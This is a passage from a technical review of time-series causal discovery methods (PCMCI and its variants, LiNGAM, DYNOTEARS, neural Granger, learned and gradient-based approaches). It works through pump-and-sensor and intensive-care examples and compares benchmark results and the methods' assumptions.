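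In a plant full of sensors, leaving variables out risks missing a common cause like the pump, but including them all can hide the true links. Runge and colleagues designed PCMCI to condition on only the few variables that matter. With all seven artificial series included, it still found the Pacific link more than 80% of the time.

### PCMCI, stage one: candidate parents

In a causal graph, the parents of a variable are its direct causes. The first stage of PCMCI draws up a short list of candidate parents for each variable, with a faster version of the PC search. For the sensor reading Z(t) in the pump example, with lags of up to two steps, it works as follows:

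1. The list starts with every series at every lag: X, Y and Z, each one and two steps back.
2. The method removes candidates that do not correlate with Z(t). Only X(t−2), with a correlation of 0.8, and Y(t−1), with 0.64, remain.
3. It sorts the remaining candidates by strength and tests each one given the strongest of the others. Y(t−1) has a partial correlation of zero given X(t−2), so it drops out. X(t−2) stays, with 0.62.
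4. It would next condition on the two strongest others, then three, until no untested conditions were left. Here the list already has only one entry.

The PC algorithm tries many combinations of conditioning variables at each step, and each extra test is another chance to delete a true link. PCMCI tries only the combination of the strongest candidates. In a strongly autocorrelated series, the strongest candidate is usually the target's own last value, and conditioning on it removes much of the noise that hides a true cause.

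Runge and colleagues deliberately used lenient p-value cutoffs of 0.1 to 0.4 for keeping a candidate on the list, because losing a true parent does more harm at the second stage than keeping a false one. In simulations with 100 series and 150 time steps, the lists contained more than 80% of the true parents, but more than 80% of their entries were not true parents. The lists were still far shorter than the complete past, which had 500 entries.

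### PCMCI, stage two: the momentary conditional independence test

The second stage tests every pair of series at every lag, including pairs that the first stage rejected. For a possible link from A to B with lag τ, the momentary conditional independence (MCI) test checks whether

A(t−τ) ⫫ B(t) | P(B(t)) without A(t−τ), P(A(t−τ)).

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and P stands for the candidate parents from stage one. If the test rejects independence, PCMCI draws an arrow from A to B and labels it with the lag.

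Conditioning on the parents of B removes indirect links and links due to common causes. In theory, this is enough to find the right graph. In practice, autocorrelation makes ordinary p-values too small, and conditioning on the parents of A as well deals with this.

Suppose two unrelated tank temperatures each equal 0.9 times their previous value plus fresh noise. Both drift slowly, so over a limited period they may well drift together or in opposite directions. With 500 independent readings, a correlation beyond ±0.088 would be significant at the 5% level. But 500 readings of these temperatures are equivalent to only about 52 independent ones, so about half of all such unrelated pairs would pass that threshold.

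Each temperature's candidate parents include its own previous value. After the MCI test regresses both temperatures on those previous values, only the new noise in each is left. This noise is independent from one step to the next, as the ordinary p-value formula requires, so about 5% of unrelated pairs pass the threshold instead of half. The test is called "momentary" because it focuses on what is new in A at one moment.

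When Runge and colleagues ran the test without conditioning on A's parents, it produced too many false links. Removing the autocorrelation from every series first did not solve the problem either. In their linear simulations, the full test kept false positives near the chosen 5%, whereas the PC algorithm's rate reached 25% for some strongly autocorrelated pairs. The mathematical argument assumes that noise adds to the other influences and that the regressions completely remove the influence of the past, so p-values from short records are still approximate.

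PCMCI achieved this control without missing more links. With 150 time steps, the lag-by-lag Granger test found about 80% of the true links among five series and 40% among 20. It could not run on larger systems because there were more lagged values to include than time steps in the record. PCMCI's average detection rate was higher at every size, and with ten series it found 99% of the links at least 70% of the time. These simulations met the method's assumptions, so the results measure the efficiency of the tests, not their success in a real plant.

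On the pump data, the second stage tests 18 lagged links (three series acting on three series at two lags). It finds X(t−1) → Y(t) and X(t−2) → Z(t), each with a partial correlation of 0.8. The other 16 links don't exist, but at a 5% threshold the tests will report an average of 0.8 of them by chance. With dozens of sensors, the same threshold would produce hundreds of false links. PCMCI can therefore adjust the p-values to limit the expected share of false links among those it reports.

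If X isn't recorded, PCMCI makes the same mistake as the Granger test. No variable on the list can account for the correlation between the sensors, so PCMCI reports Y(t−1) → Z(t) with a strength of 0.64. Its better control of autocorrelation doesn't correct for an unrecorded common cause.

### Choosing the independence test

PCMCI works with any test of conditional independence, and Runge and colleagues supplied three for continuous data. Partial correlation is fast but detects only linear relations. GPDC fits a flexible curve and then tests the residuals for any dependence, linear or not. CMI compares nearby data points, without fitting a curve, to estimate conditional mutual information, which is zero only if the variables are conditionally independent.

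The choice of test can change the graph. Suppose one pump sets the pressure in two pipes, and the pressure rises with the square of the pump setting in one pipe and falls with the square in the other. A straight-line regression on the setting leaves both curves in the residuals, so partial correlation produces a false link between the pipes. GPDC removes the curves and finds no link. If the pump setting instead multiplies a disturbance in each pipe, so that both pressures fluctuate more at high settings, GPDC can fail too, but CMI can handle this case.

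Flexible tests take much longer to run than partial correlation and need more data, since they detect linear relations less reliably in a small sample. An analyst who expects roughly linear behaviour near a plant's usual operating point may reasonably choose partial correlation, but should then read a missing arrow as "no linear link found".

The analyst must also choose the time step and the longest lag. *Sensor data-driven analysis for identification of causal relationships between exposure to air pollution and respiratory rate in asthmatics* (2023) applied a linear and a nonlinear test to wearable-sensor data, at resolutions of one and 15 minutes, with lags of up to eight hours. Eight hours contain 480 lags at one-minute resolution and 32 at 15-minute resolution. Searching the coarser data takes much less computation, but an effect that takes three minutes can begin and end within a single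 time step.

### Same-step links and hidden common causes

PCMCI can link two variables within the same time step, but it doesn't give the link a direction. It also assumes that every causal effect takes at least one time step. Runge's extension, PCMCI+, drops this assumption. It first builds the lists of lagged candidates as PCMCI does, then repeats the MCI test with different sets of same-step neighbours as additional conditions. Finally, it applies the PC algorithm's rules for directing links.

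Those rules can use autocorrelation. Suppose A and B are linked within a time step, and A also depends on its own previous value. If A acts on B, A's previous value affects B through the current A, so the two are related until the analysis conditions on the current A. If B acts on A, A's previous value is unrelated to B, and conditioning on the current A would create a relation between them. The direction can therefore be identified from the test results. Without autocorrelation or a third variable, the link would stay undirected.

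In simulations with five strongly autocorrelated series, 500 time steps and a 1% threshold, PCMCI+ found 66% of the true lagged links between different series and 87% of the true same-step links. It correctly classified 75% of the true same-step links, including those that should stay undirected. False positives stayed below 1%.

In October 2026, Runge corrected an error in the first stage of PCMCI+, which could stop early and leave unnecessary candidates on the lists. The correction hardly changed average accuracy, but with strong autocorrelation it changed the final graph in up to 12% of simulations with five series and 59% of those with 20. Version 6.0 of Tigramite, the software package for these methods, contains the correction, so rerunning an older analysis with it may add or remove individual arrows.

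LPCMCI, or Latent PCMCI, is for records that may omit a common cause. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024), a review of causal methods, classes it as a variant of PCMCI, and Butler and colleagues list it among the methods that relax the assumption of a complete record. Its graph can contain a two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause, and it can leave the end of an arrow undecided. Recording more variables can help settle such cases. Y and Z from the pump example aren't enough on their own, because connected pipes would produce identical statistics, so an undecided arrow is the most that the data can support.

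### Reducing the number of tests

In the worst case, PCMCI runs N³τ² + N²τ tests for N series and lags of up to τ steps, so the number of tests grows with the cube of the number of series. For the 51 variables of the SWaT water plant and five lags, that would be about 3.3 million tests. The worst case requires every variable to be linked to every other, and most real searches finish much sooner.

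*Efficient Constraint-based Window Causal Graph Discovery in Time Series with Multiple Time Lags* (Xia, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents CDiT, a method that reduces the number of tests so that it grows with the square of the number of series. For each ordered pair, CDiT first looks for the shortest lag at which the two series are related, directly or indirectly. If it finds none, it drops the pair. Otherwise it tests for a direct link at that lag and every longer one, conditioning on the relevant past of all the other series. Each pair needs at most 2τ tests, so the SWaT example would need at most about 25,500.

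On NetSim, a brain-imaging benchmark with 15 series, CDiT took 0.9 seconds and PCMCI took 159. Both found all the true links, but 60% of CDiT's links were correct compared with 27% of PCMCI's. On a gene network with only 80 time points, 50% of CDiT's links were correct compared with 9% of PCMCI's, but CDiT found only 18% of the true links, half as many as PCMCI. This fits Xia and colleagues' acknowledgement that some of CDiT's tests condition on many variables, which makes them likely to miss real links. CDiT also cannot handle effects that occur within a single time step or hidden common causes, so its speed is most useful for large, densely sampled systems in which nearly all relevant variables are measured.

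### Reading the results

The methods' outputs differ from each other as well as from a learned graph:

| Method | Links | Lags | Strength | Evidence for each link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned graph, as in GDN | Chosen to improve forecasts | None | Similarity score without a causal sign | None |
| Granger test | Directed, one result per ordered pair | In the regression coefficients | Regression coefficients | F-statistic and p-value |
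| PCMCI | Directed if lagged, undirected within a step | Yes | MCI test statistic | p-value |
| PCMCI+ | Also directs some same-step links | Yes | Statistic from the test with the largest p-value | Cautious p-value |
| CDiT | Directed, lagged only | Yes | None | Result of the test |

For the pump, PCMCI would show an operator that X acts on Z after two steps, with a positive partial correlation of 0.8. A learned graph would show only the strength of the link.

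A conditional independence search can also show why a link is missing. The PC algorithm and PCMCI+ store which variables they conditioned on when they found two others independent. An engineer who expected an arrow from Y to Z could see that it disappeared after conditioning on X(t−2), and could check this against the piping plans. GDN does not produce a comparable record when it selects neighbours. This record improves interpretability, but it explains the data. PCMCI does not train a forecaster, so its graph describes what a forecasting model computes only if someone builds the model from the graph.

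PCMCI with partial correlation has no random starting weights, so two runs with the same data and settings give the same graph, whereas two training runs of GDN or MTGNN can give different ones. But a wrong lag limit or a missing pump record can still cause errors in the graph, and a second run would repeat them.

PCMCI returns a strength and a p-value for each link, although *Causality for Earth Science* describes the p-values as the strength of the links. The two should be interpreted separately because a long record can make a weak link's p-value tiny without changing its strength.

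Nor is the strength the effect that an operator would see after changing a setting. For a linear link with coefficient c, the MCI partial correlation is

c × σ_A / √(σ_B² + c² × σ_A²),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the fresh noise in the cause and the effect. With random pump settings this gives 0.8. With persistent settings, the fresh noise in X has a variance of only 0.19, and the strength falls to 0.5. The pipes have not changed, and raising X by one unit still raises Z by 0.8 units two steps later.

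The user can obtain that effect by regressing each variable on the parents that the search found. *CITS* (Biswas, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in its method for recordings of brain activity and uses the regression coefficients as the weights of the arrows. In the pump example, the regression of Z on X(t−2) gives 0.8 whether or not the settings persist. A wrong graph would give wrong effects, such as the false 0.64 for Y when X is missing.

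Missing arrows usually deserve more confidence than reported ones. As Runge and colleagues point out, an unrecorded variable can create a link between two series that don't affect each other, but it is less likely to hide a real one. But a missing arrow is informative only if the test could have detected the effect. In the climate example, the Granger test with seven added series missed a real link 60% of the time. In those cases, an analyst who treated the missing arrow as evidence would have concluded that the Pacific has no influence on Canadian temperatures.

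## How do noise-based, optimisation-based and neural methods find causal links?

When two variables change within the same time step, PCMCI leaves their link undirected, and PCMCI+ needs autocorrelation or a third variable to determine its direction. Noise-based methods infer the direction from the shape of the random disturbances' distribution. Optimisation-based methods fit all the links at once, and neural methods do not assume that effects are linear.

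### Direction from the shape of the noise

Suppose a plant logs a pump's speed and a flow once a minute, and the flow responds within seconds. Both readings are deviations from their usual values. At every step the speed is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

flow = speed + e,

where e is a disturbance that is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the speed.

Regressing flow on speed gives a slope of 1 and leaves e as the residual, which is independent of speed. Regressing speed on flow gives a slope of 0.5 and leaves speed − 0.5 × flow. This residual is uncorrelated with flow but not independent of it, because it is always 0 when flow is 2 or −2 and either 1 or −1 when flow is 0. Only the regression in the causal direction leaves an independent residual, so the analyst can tell that speed acts on flow.

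If speed and e were normally distributed (Gaussian), both regressions would leave independent residuals, so the direction could not be determined from the data. Hyvärinen and Smith (2013) call the problem "fundamentally ill-posed" for Gaussian data.

LiNGAM, the Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model, applies this idea to any number of variables. It assumes linear effects, independent disturbances that are not normally distributed, no loops and no unrecorded common causes. *DirectLiNGAM* (Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues, 2011) fits the model by finding the variable that is most independent of the residuals when the others are regressed on it. It places that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its effect from the others and repeats the search among them. The procedure takes a small fixed number of steps and converges to the right answer if the data strictly follow the model.

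VARLiNGAM extends the method to time series. Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity*, write the system as

x(t) = B₀x(t) + B₁x(t−1) + … + B_k x(t−k) + e(t).

Here x(t) contains all the series at time t, the matrix B₀ contains the same-step effects, and B₁ to B_k contain the lagged effects. The algorithm has four steps:

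1. Fit an ordinary vector autoregression, which gives the lagged coefficients M₁ to M_k.
2. Compute the residuals, the part of each reading that the past does not predict.
3. Apply LiNGAM to the residuals to obtain B₀.
4. Correct the lagged effects with B_τ = (I − B₀)M_τ, where I is the identity matrix.

The fourth step is needed because an autoregression can represent a same-step effect as a lagged one. In an example from Hyvärinen and colleagues, two series each carry over 0.9 of their previous value, and the second also adds its full current value to the first. The autoregression gives a lagged effect of 0.9 from the second series to the first, which the fourth step corrects to zero. In a chain of three series, the autoregression produces a lagged link from the first to the third, although neither directly affects the other at any lag. The linear Granger test uses the same autoregression,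 so it produces the same errors.

Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that VARLiNGAM is likely to fail completely if the disturbances are close to normally distributed. They expect many real disturbances to be non-normal enough because their variance changes over time, as it does in market prices and brain recordings. An analyst can check this by examining the distribution of the estimated disturbances. VARLiNGAM allows a causal reading of the coefficients, but Hyvärinen and colleagues do not expect it to forecast better than an ordinary autoregression.

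The shape of the noise can also help reveal missing variables. In the example of one pump feeding two pipes, VARLiNGAM would still report a false arrow from Y to Z if the record omitted the pump. But if the pump settings are not normally distributed, this plant and the one with connected pipes no longer have identical statistics. Z(t) − 0.64 × Y(t−1) is independent of Y(t−1) when the pipes are connected, but uncorrelated with it and still dependent on it when a hidden pump feeds both. With enough data, an analyst who tests for independence can detect that the model is wrong.

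### Fitting the whole graph at once

DYNOTEARS uses the same linear model but estimates the same-step and lagged links together. Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, minimise

(1/2n) × ‖C − CW − PA‖² + λ_W‖W‖₁ + λ_A‖A‖₁, subject to h(W) = 0.

C is a table of the current readings with n rows, and P contains the earlier readings. W and A contain the weights of the same-step and lagged links, respectively. The first term is the squared error of the fit. The next two terms penalise the absolute sizes of the weights, so a link keeps a nonzero weight only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Most weak links therefore get a weight of zero. The analyst chooses the strengths of the two penalties, λ_W and λ_A.

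The condition h(W) = 0 forbids loops among the same-step links. Lagged links need no such condition because they always run forward in time. The function is

h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d,

where W∘W contains the squares of the weights, exp is the matrix exponential, tr adds up the diagonal entries, and d is the number of variables. If M stands for W∘W, the exponential is I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 and so on. The diagonal of M² contains the product of the squared weights around every loop of two links, the diagonal of M³ does the same for three links, and I contributes exactly d. Since no squared weight is negative, nothing cancels, and h is zero only if there are no loops. For two variables with a weight of 0.5 one way and 0.4 the other, h is about 0.04. Removing either link makes it zero.

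Older methods that scored whole graphs had to search through a vast number of loop-free candidates. The function h, which measures how far a graph is from being loop-free, changes smoothly with the weights. A standard optimiser can therefore start from a graph with loops and remove them gradually, using a growing penalty on h in the objective. The analyst then deletes any weights below a chosen threshold.

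In linear simulations with 500 samples, DYNOTEARS had F1 scores close to 1 and outperformed VARLiNGAM, whose accuracy fell as the number of variables grew, even when the noise met its assumptions. But the simulated data followed the model that DYNOTEARS assumes. With real sensors, measurement units are a further problem.

In the example of pump speed and flow, speed has a variance of 1 and flow has a variance of 2. Without the penalties, an arrow from speed to flow leaves a total unexplained variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and the reverse arrow leaves 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The optimiser correctly chooses the first. If the plant records flow in a unit ten times larger, the totals become 1.01 and 0.52, and the optimiser chooses the wrong direction. If the analyst first scales both variables to a variance of 1, as is common, both totals are 1.5 and the fit favours neither direction.

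Pamfil and colleagues state that the data determine the directions of same-step arrows if the noise is non-normal, or if it is normal with a variance of 1 in every variable. Non-normal noise doesn't help in this example, because squared error depends only on variances and not on the shape of the noise. The lagged arrows can't be reversed in this way, because time order fixes their direction.

### Neural Granger methods

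Neural Granger methods train a separate network to forecast each variable from the past of all the series. For variable i, training minimises

Σ_t [x_i(t) − g_i(past of all series)]² + λ Σ_j ‖W_j‖,

where g_i is the network, W_j contains all the weights that connect series j to its first layer, and ‖W_j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If every weight in W_j is zero, series j cannot affect the forecast, and the method reports no link from j to i.

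The square root lets the penalty remove whole series from the model. As a group of weights shrinks, the penalty falls at the same rate λ all the way to zero, so a series that improves the fit by less than this gets zero weight. Without the square root, the penalty would flatten out near zero and leave many small weights. Hyvärinen and colleagues had proposed, for linear models, a similar penalty that treats all the lags of one series as a group.

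For the pump with two pipes, the network for Z needs the pump setting X, but adding Y doesn't improve its forecast, so the penalty removes Y. If the record omits X, the network keeps Y. The penalty doesn't solve the problem of duplicate sensors either, because in a linear forecast the penalty is the same whether one sensor has all the weight or two identical sensors share it.

Two common versions are cMLP, which has separate weights for each lag, and cLSTM, which processes the series step by step and does not identify lags. The Temporal Causal Discovery Framework (TCDF) also trains one network per variable, but it selects candidate causes by their attention scores. It then shuffles each candidate's values in time and keeps the link only if the forecast gets clearly worse. Hasan and colleagues report that TCDF found about 95 to 97% of delays correctly but did slightly worse on short series,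 because a deep network has many parameters to fit.

Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, compared the neural methods cMLP, cLSTM and TCDF on six groups of simulated systems. Average F1 scores were 0.55 to 0.69 for cMLP, 0.52 to 0.65 for cLSTM and 0.50 to 0.71 for TCDF. When cMLP found a true link, it gave the right lag at least 92% of the time. An engineer could therefore usually trust the lag on a correct link, but would not know which links were correct.

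If the graph learned by cMLP or cLSTM has no link from one series to another, the network has no connection through which the first could affect the forecast of the second. These graphs therefore explain the forecasts more faithfully than the graph learned by GDN, the anomaly detector. GDN's last layers mix all the sensors, so its forecast for one sensor can depend on others that the graph doesn't link to it.

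### Learning discovery from simulated examples

Causal pretraining uses a trained neural network instead of searching for a graph. Researchers simulate many systems with known graphs and train the network to map each multivariate series to its graph. The output is usually a probability for each combination of cause, effect and lag. Once trained, the network needs only one pass to process a new series, with no further fitting or testing.

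The method still depends on assumptions, which now come from the simulator. If the network receives records of Y and Z from the two plants with identical statistics, its output must be the same for both. If 90% of the training systems with such records had connected pipes, the best possible output is a 0.9 probability of a link, even for the plant where a hidden pump drives both sensors. If the simulator never left a common cause out of the records, the network would give the false link a probability close to 1.

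TD2C (Temporal Dependency to Causality) also learns from simulations, but it classifies one candidate link at a time. In *Causal Discovery in Multivariate Time Series through Mutual Information Featurization*, Paldino and Bontempi (2025) describe each candidate with 63 features, including regression coefficients, correlations between residuals, measures of non-normality and many estimates of mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, uses these features to estimate the probability of a causal link.

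One group of features builds on transfer entropy. For a possible cause A and effect B, TD2C computes

I(A(t−1); B(t) | B(t−k)),

the information that A's last value carries about B's current value once an earlier value of B is known. It subtracts the same quantity with A and B exchanged, and averages the difference over k from 1 to 15. A positive result means that more information flows from A to B than back.

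Paldino and Bontempi argue that this asymmetry survives when independence tests become uninformative. In an example graph with a common cause, they count 1,186 routes by which information can pass forwards at a lag of one step, and 898 backwards. But every graph in that comparison also contains a real link from A to B. In the pump example with X missing, there is no link between Y and Z, yet the forward information from Y to Z is 0.26 and the backward information is 0, only because Y responds to the pump sooner than Z does. The classifier therefore needs its other features.

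The training set contained 3,240 series of five variables from nine kinds of nonlinear process, and the test set contained 1,080 series from nine other kinds. The average results on the test set were:

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD2C | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| PCMCI, partial correlation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Granger test with all series | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| VARLiNGAM | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
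| DYNOTEARS | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Only TD2C's advantage in recall was statistically significant, meaning that it reliably missed fewer links. DYNOTEARS scored far below the values near 1 that it reached in its own linear simulations, which shows how much a ranking of methods depends on who wrote the simulator. TD2C's developers also wrote its simulator, although they kept the training and test processes separate.

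TD2C is harder to audit than PCMCI. The two features that mattered most to its classifier were both correlations involving regression residuals, and the transfer entropy difference ranked ninth. Because this ranking describes the classifier in general, an engineer can't use it to explain why a particular arrow appeared. With a conditional independence search, the engineer can identify which variable led to an arrow's removal. TD2C is also slow without parallel computing. On a series with 25 variables, it took 1,618 seconds with one processor job and 57 seconds with 50, while PCMCI took less than four seconds.

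### Gradients of a trained transformer

Some recent work starts from a forecaster that nobody trained to find a graph. A transformer is a network that combines its inputs through layers of attention. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, argue that a transformer trained to forecast already contains the lagged causal graph, and that its gradients reveal it. For a target i and a past reading x_j(t−ℓ), they define

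H = E[(∂ log p(x_i(t) | past) / ∂x_j(t−ℓ))²].

Here p is the probability density of the target's next value, the derivative measures how the density changes with the past reading, and E averages over the data. With normal noise of constant variance, H is proportional to the average squared gradient of the forecast. Wang and colleagues prove that H is positive exactly when the past reading is a direct cause, under these conditions:

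1. Once the direct causes are known, unrecorded influences on the target carry no information about the other past readings.
2. No effect occurs within a single time step.
3. The window of past readings contains every direct cause.
4. The data satisfy faithfulness.
5. The data vary enough, and the density is smooth enough, for the derivatives to be meaningful. This rules out sensors that are exact copies of each other.

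In the proof, the first condition implies that a reading that is not a direct cause adds nothing to the forecast once the direct causes are known, so its derivative is zero. Faithfulness implies that a direct cause does add something, so its derivative can't be zero everywhere.

In the pump example, the ideal forecast of Z has a gradient of 0.8 for X(t−2) and 0 for Y(t−1), as it should. If the record omits X, the gradient for Y(t−1) rises to 0.64. The first condition then fails because the unrecorded pump setting is correlated with Y.

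The proof applies to any model that has learned the true distribution of the next value and doesn't depend on the transformer's design, despite what the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues confirm this with a convolutional network, which did about as well as the deep transformer in many settings. The theorem essentially extends Granger causality from average forecasts to whole distributions and states when the result is causal in Pearl's sense.

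In practice, the transformer method extracts a graph by multiplying each input by an adjusted gradient, averaging the absolute results, and keeping the k inputs with the highest averages for each target. The user chooses k, so the number of arrows is partly an assumption. In simulations with 10 to 50 variables, the method matched or beat PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and VARLiNGAM overall, most clearly for nonlinear effects, long lags and systems that changed over time. It needed a lot of data. The simulated records had 50,000 to a million time steps, and a million one-second readings take more than 11 days to collect. Simpler methods did well with less data when the effects were linear. The transformer also found more false links as the number of hidden variables grew.

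Chronos-2, an existing foundation model, did less well. Without further training, it produced only a rough graph even for linear systems, and Wang and colleagues do not yet consider such models practical for causal discovery. Further training on the system's own data improved both the forecasts and the graph.

### Probing a forecaster from outside

Causal-INSIGHT obtains a graph without using gradients or looking inside the network. Redden and colleagues proceed as follows:

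1. Train a forecaster and freeze it.
2. Set one variable at one time step to an extreme value, usually its maximum, and rerun the forecasts.
3. For every other variable, record the largest change in its forecast as the strength of the link, and the delay before that change as the lag.
4. Rank the links and decide how many to keep.

For the last step, they choose the graph with the lowest value of

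Σ_j [n log(MSE_j) + λ k_j log(n)],

where n is the number of forecasts, k_j is the number of causes that the graph gives variable j, and MSE_j is the forecaster's mean squared error when it receives only those causes. The score rewards a graph that preserves the forecasts with few links. On simulated brain-imaging data, the chosen graphs reached on average 91% of the best F1 available from the ranking, although the choice made no use of the true graph.

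Causal-INSIGHT's probing mainly improved the estimated timing of causal links and hardly improved the links themselves. When applied to CausalFormer, a transformer designed for causal discovery, it raised the share of correct lags by a median of 0.30 compared with CausalFormer's own readout. Causal-INSIGHT also keeps at most one arrow between any two variables, so it can't represent a drug that affects a patient's state while the state determines the dose.

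Redden and colleagues present the result as a graph of the forecaster, and their comparison on Lorenz-96, a simulated chaotic system with ten variables, supports this choice. The same probing gave an F1 score of 0.48 with a simple network and 0.73 with CausalFormer. The system was the same, so the difference came from what each forecaster had learned.

### Whether the graph describes the model or the system

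Wang and colleagues raised each input by one standard deviation and found that the change in the forecast closely followed the gradient scores. They call this an intervention, but it acts only on the forecaster's input, so it tests explanation fidelity and not whether the graph is true of the system. The pump example shows how the two can come apart:

| Situation | Graph read from the forecaster | True of the forecaster? | True of the plant? |
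|---|---|---|---|
| The record includes the pump and training succeeds | X → Z | Yes | Yes |
| The record omits the pump | Y → Z | Yes | No |
| A second gauge copies X, and the forecaster uses the copy | Copy → Z | Yes | No |
| Training leaves a chance dependence on Y | X → Z and Y → Z | Yes | Only the first arrow |

A graph of the forecaster is still useful in the last three rows. For example, an engineer who sees an arrow from a duplicate gauge learns that the forecast will fail if that gauge breaks, but should not expect to change Z by adjusting the gauge.

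Probing can mislead even about the forecaster itself. Setting Y to its maximum while X stays low creates a combination that the pump rarely produces, so the response may reflect how the network extrapolates rather than how it forecasts in normal use.

### Constraints from experts and language models

Engineers often know that some links are impossible. For example, a sensor far downstream may have no physical way to affect a pump. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that before non-Gaussian methods existed, most practical analyses of same-step effects needed such knowledge because covariances alone could not determine the model. An analyst can apply this knowledge in almost any method, whether by fixing a weight at zero in DYNOTEARS, removing an input from a neural Granger network, or leaving a test out of PCMCI.

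Ruling out impossible links in advance helps more as the number of variables grows. The 51 variables of the SWaT water plant have 12,750 possible links between different variables over five lags. If few of them are real, tests at a 5% threshold would produce about 640 false links. Using piping plans to correctly rule out 90% of the possible links before testing would reduce this to about 64.

A wrong constraint can create errors elsewhere in the graph. If an engineer forbids the link from pump X to sensor Z, a method that fits regressions, such as DYNOTEARS, will use Y as a substitute and report a false link from Y to Z, just as if the pump were missing from the data. Giving doubtful links a higher penalty is safer than forbidding them, because strong evidence can still restore them. GTS, a forecaster, uses a soft constraint of this kind by penalising departures from a reference graph during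 training.

Proposed links can also come from another model. Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated series with hidden variables. They used LPCMCI, a variant of PCMCI designed for such data, and allowed it to consider only the links that the transformer had found. The combined graph was substantially more accurate than the transformer's own, and the restriction made LPCMCI's search much smaller. However, LPCMCI cannot recover a true link that the transformer missed.

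A language model can suggest causal links from variable names and manuals instead of the readings. It may infer from the names alone that a pump setting probably affects a flow, but it cannot determine which pump feeds which pipe in a particular plant without the plans. Its output is therefore better suited to adjusting penalties than to forbidding links outright. A fair test requires a system whose graph has not been published, because the model's training data may include the graphs of well-known benchmarks.

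## What do the methods assume, and what happens when the assumptions fail?

Each method in the last two sections finds the right graph only under certain conditions, and an analyst can rarely confirm those conditions from the data. The main ones are:

| Assumption | What breaks it in a plant | What breaks it in an intensive care unit |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden confounders: the record includes every common cause | Outside temperature affects several readings, but nobody logs it | Doctors respond to a patient's appearance, which never enters the database |
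| Faithfulness: every independence reflects a missing link, not a cancellation | A controller holds a tank level steady | Nurses adjust a drug to keep blood pressure at a target |
| Stable relations: the links and their strengths stay the same | Pipes clog and valves wear | The patient recovers or gets worse |
| Fast sampling: the time step is no longer than the true lag | A flow responds in seconds, but the plant logs it once a minute | A drug acts in minutes, but laboratory results arrive hours apart |
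| Correct functional form: the test or model can represent the effect | A pump works best at medium speed | Low and high temperatures are both dangerous |
| Values missing at random: gaps do not depend on the missing values | A gauge fails when it overheats | Doctors order a test because they are worried |

Some methods need fewer assumptions than others. LPCMCI allows hidden common causes, and VARLiNGAM can do without faithfulness if the noise is not normally distributed. But of the 11 methods whose assumptions *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists, none explicitly supports hidden common causes, measurement error or relations that change over time, and only two accept missing data.

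### Noisy gauges, cancelling effects and slow logging

Recording a common cause does not help much if the gauge is inaccurate. In the example of one pump feeding two pipes, conditioning on the pump setting X removes the entire 0.64 correlation between sensors Y and Z. If the gauge for X adds random error with the same variance as X, conditioning on its reading leaves a partial correlation of 0.47, so PCMCI would report a false link from Y to Z. A longer record would only make the link look more significant.

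Cancellation, by contrast, hides real links. Exact cancellation is unlikely in most systems, but controllers are designed to produce it. Suppose a tank's inflow varies at random and a controller sets the outflow to match it, with a small random error. The level is then uncorrelated with the inflow, although extra inflow would raise the level if the outflow stayed fixed. The PC algorithm starts by deleting links between uncorrelated variables, so it would delete the link between inflow and level. A regression of the level on both flows could still find the link, but it would need a long record because the two flows are nearly identical.

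Logging data too slowly can change which links appear in the causal graph. Suppose a pump setting A takes a new random value every second and determines a flow B one second later, which determines a pressure C one second after that. If the plant logs all three every two seconds, each logged value of C depends on an unlogged value of B, which depends on a logged value of A. In the logged data, A therefore appears to affect C directly, and B appears unrelated to both. An engineer would conclude that the flow does not affect the pressure, although forcing the flow to a new value would change it.

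Simulation studies have covered these two problems less than hidden common causes. CausalCompass tests neither cancellation nor slow logging. *TimeGraph* (Ferdous, Hossain and Gani, 2025) provides irregularly sampled data sets for other researchers, but compares algorithms only on regularly sampled ones.

### Why missing test results carry information

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Values are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to the data, as when a network connection occasionally drops. They are missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values. They are missing not at random if that chance depends on the missing value itself or on an unrecorded variable.

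Laboratory results usually belong to the last kind, since a missing result suggests that no doctor was worried enough to order the test. Lactate, for example, builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If its true level is 4 in 20% of patient-hours and 1 in the rest, and doctors order the test in 90% of the high-lactate hours and 10% of the others, the average recorded level is 3.1, but the true average is 1.6. Carrying the last result forward, a common way to fill gaps, would keep a patient's lactate high in the data long after the patient had recovered and the doctor had stopped testing.

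Keeping only the hours that have a result causes a different error. Suppose low blood pressure and fever each occur in 20% of hours, independently, and doctors order a blood test whenever they see either. Fever then occurs in 20% of the tested hours with low pressure and in all of the tested hours without it, since fever was the only other reason to test. In this subset, low pressure appears to protect patients from fever, and a discovery method would probably link the two.

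The order itself also predicts deterioration, so a forecasting model can gain accuracy by using it. But an arrow from the order to the patient's decline would be wrong in a causal graph, because both result from an illness that the doctor saw but the database may not record.

### Breaking one assumption at a time

CausalCompass measures how such failures affect the methods' accuracy. Yi and colleagues simulated systems with known graphs, added one complication at a time and scored the 11 methods. The table gives the average AUPRC over five linear data sets with 10 variables and 1,000 time steps. Guessing would score 0.11. CUTS+ is a neural Granger method that fills in missing data while it learns the graph.

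| Complication | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | cMLP | cLSTM | CUTS+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trend and seasonal cycle | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Hidden common causes for about half of the pairs | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
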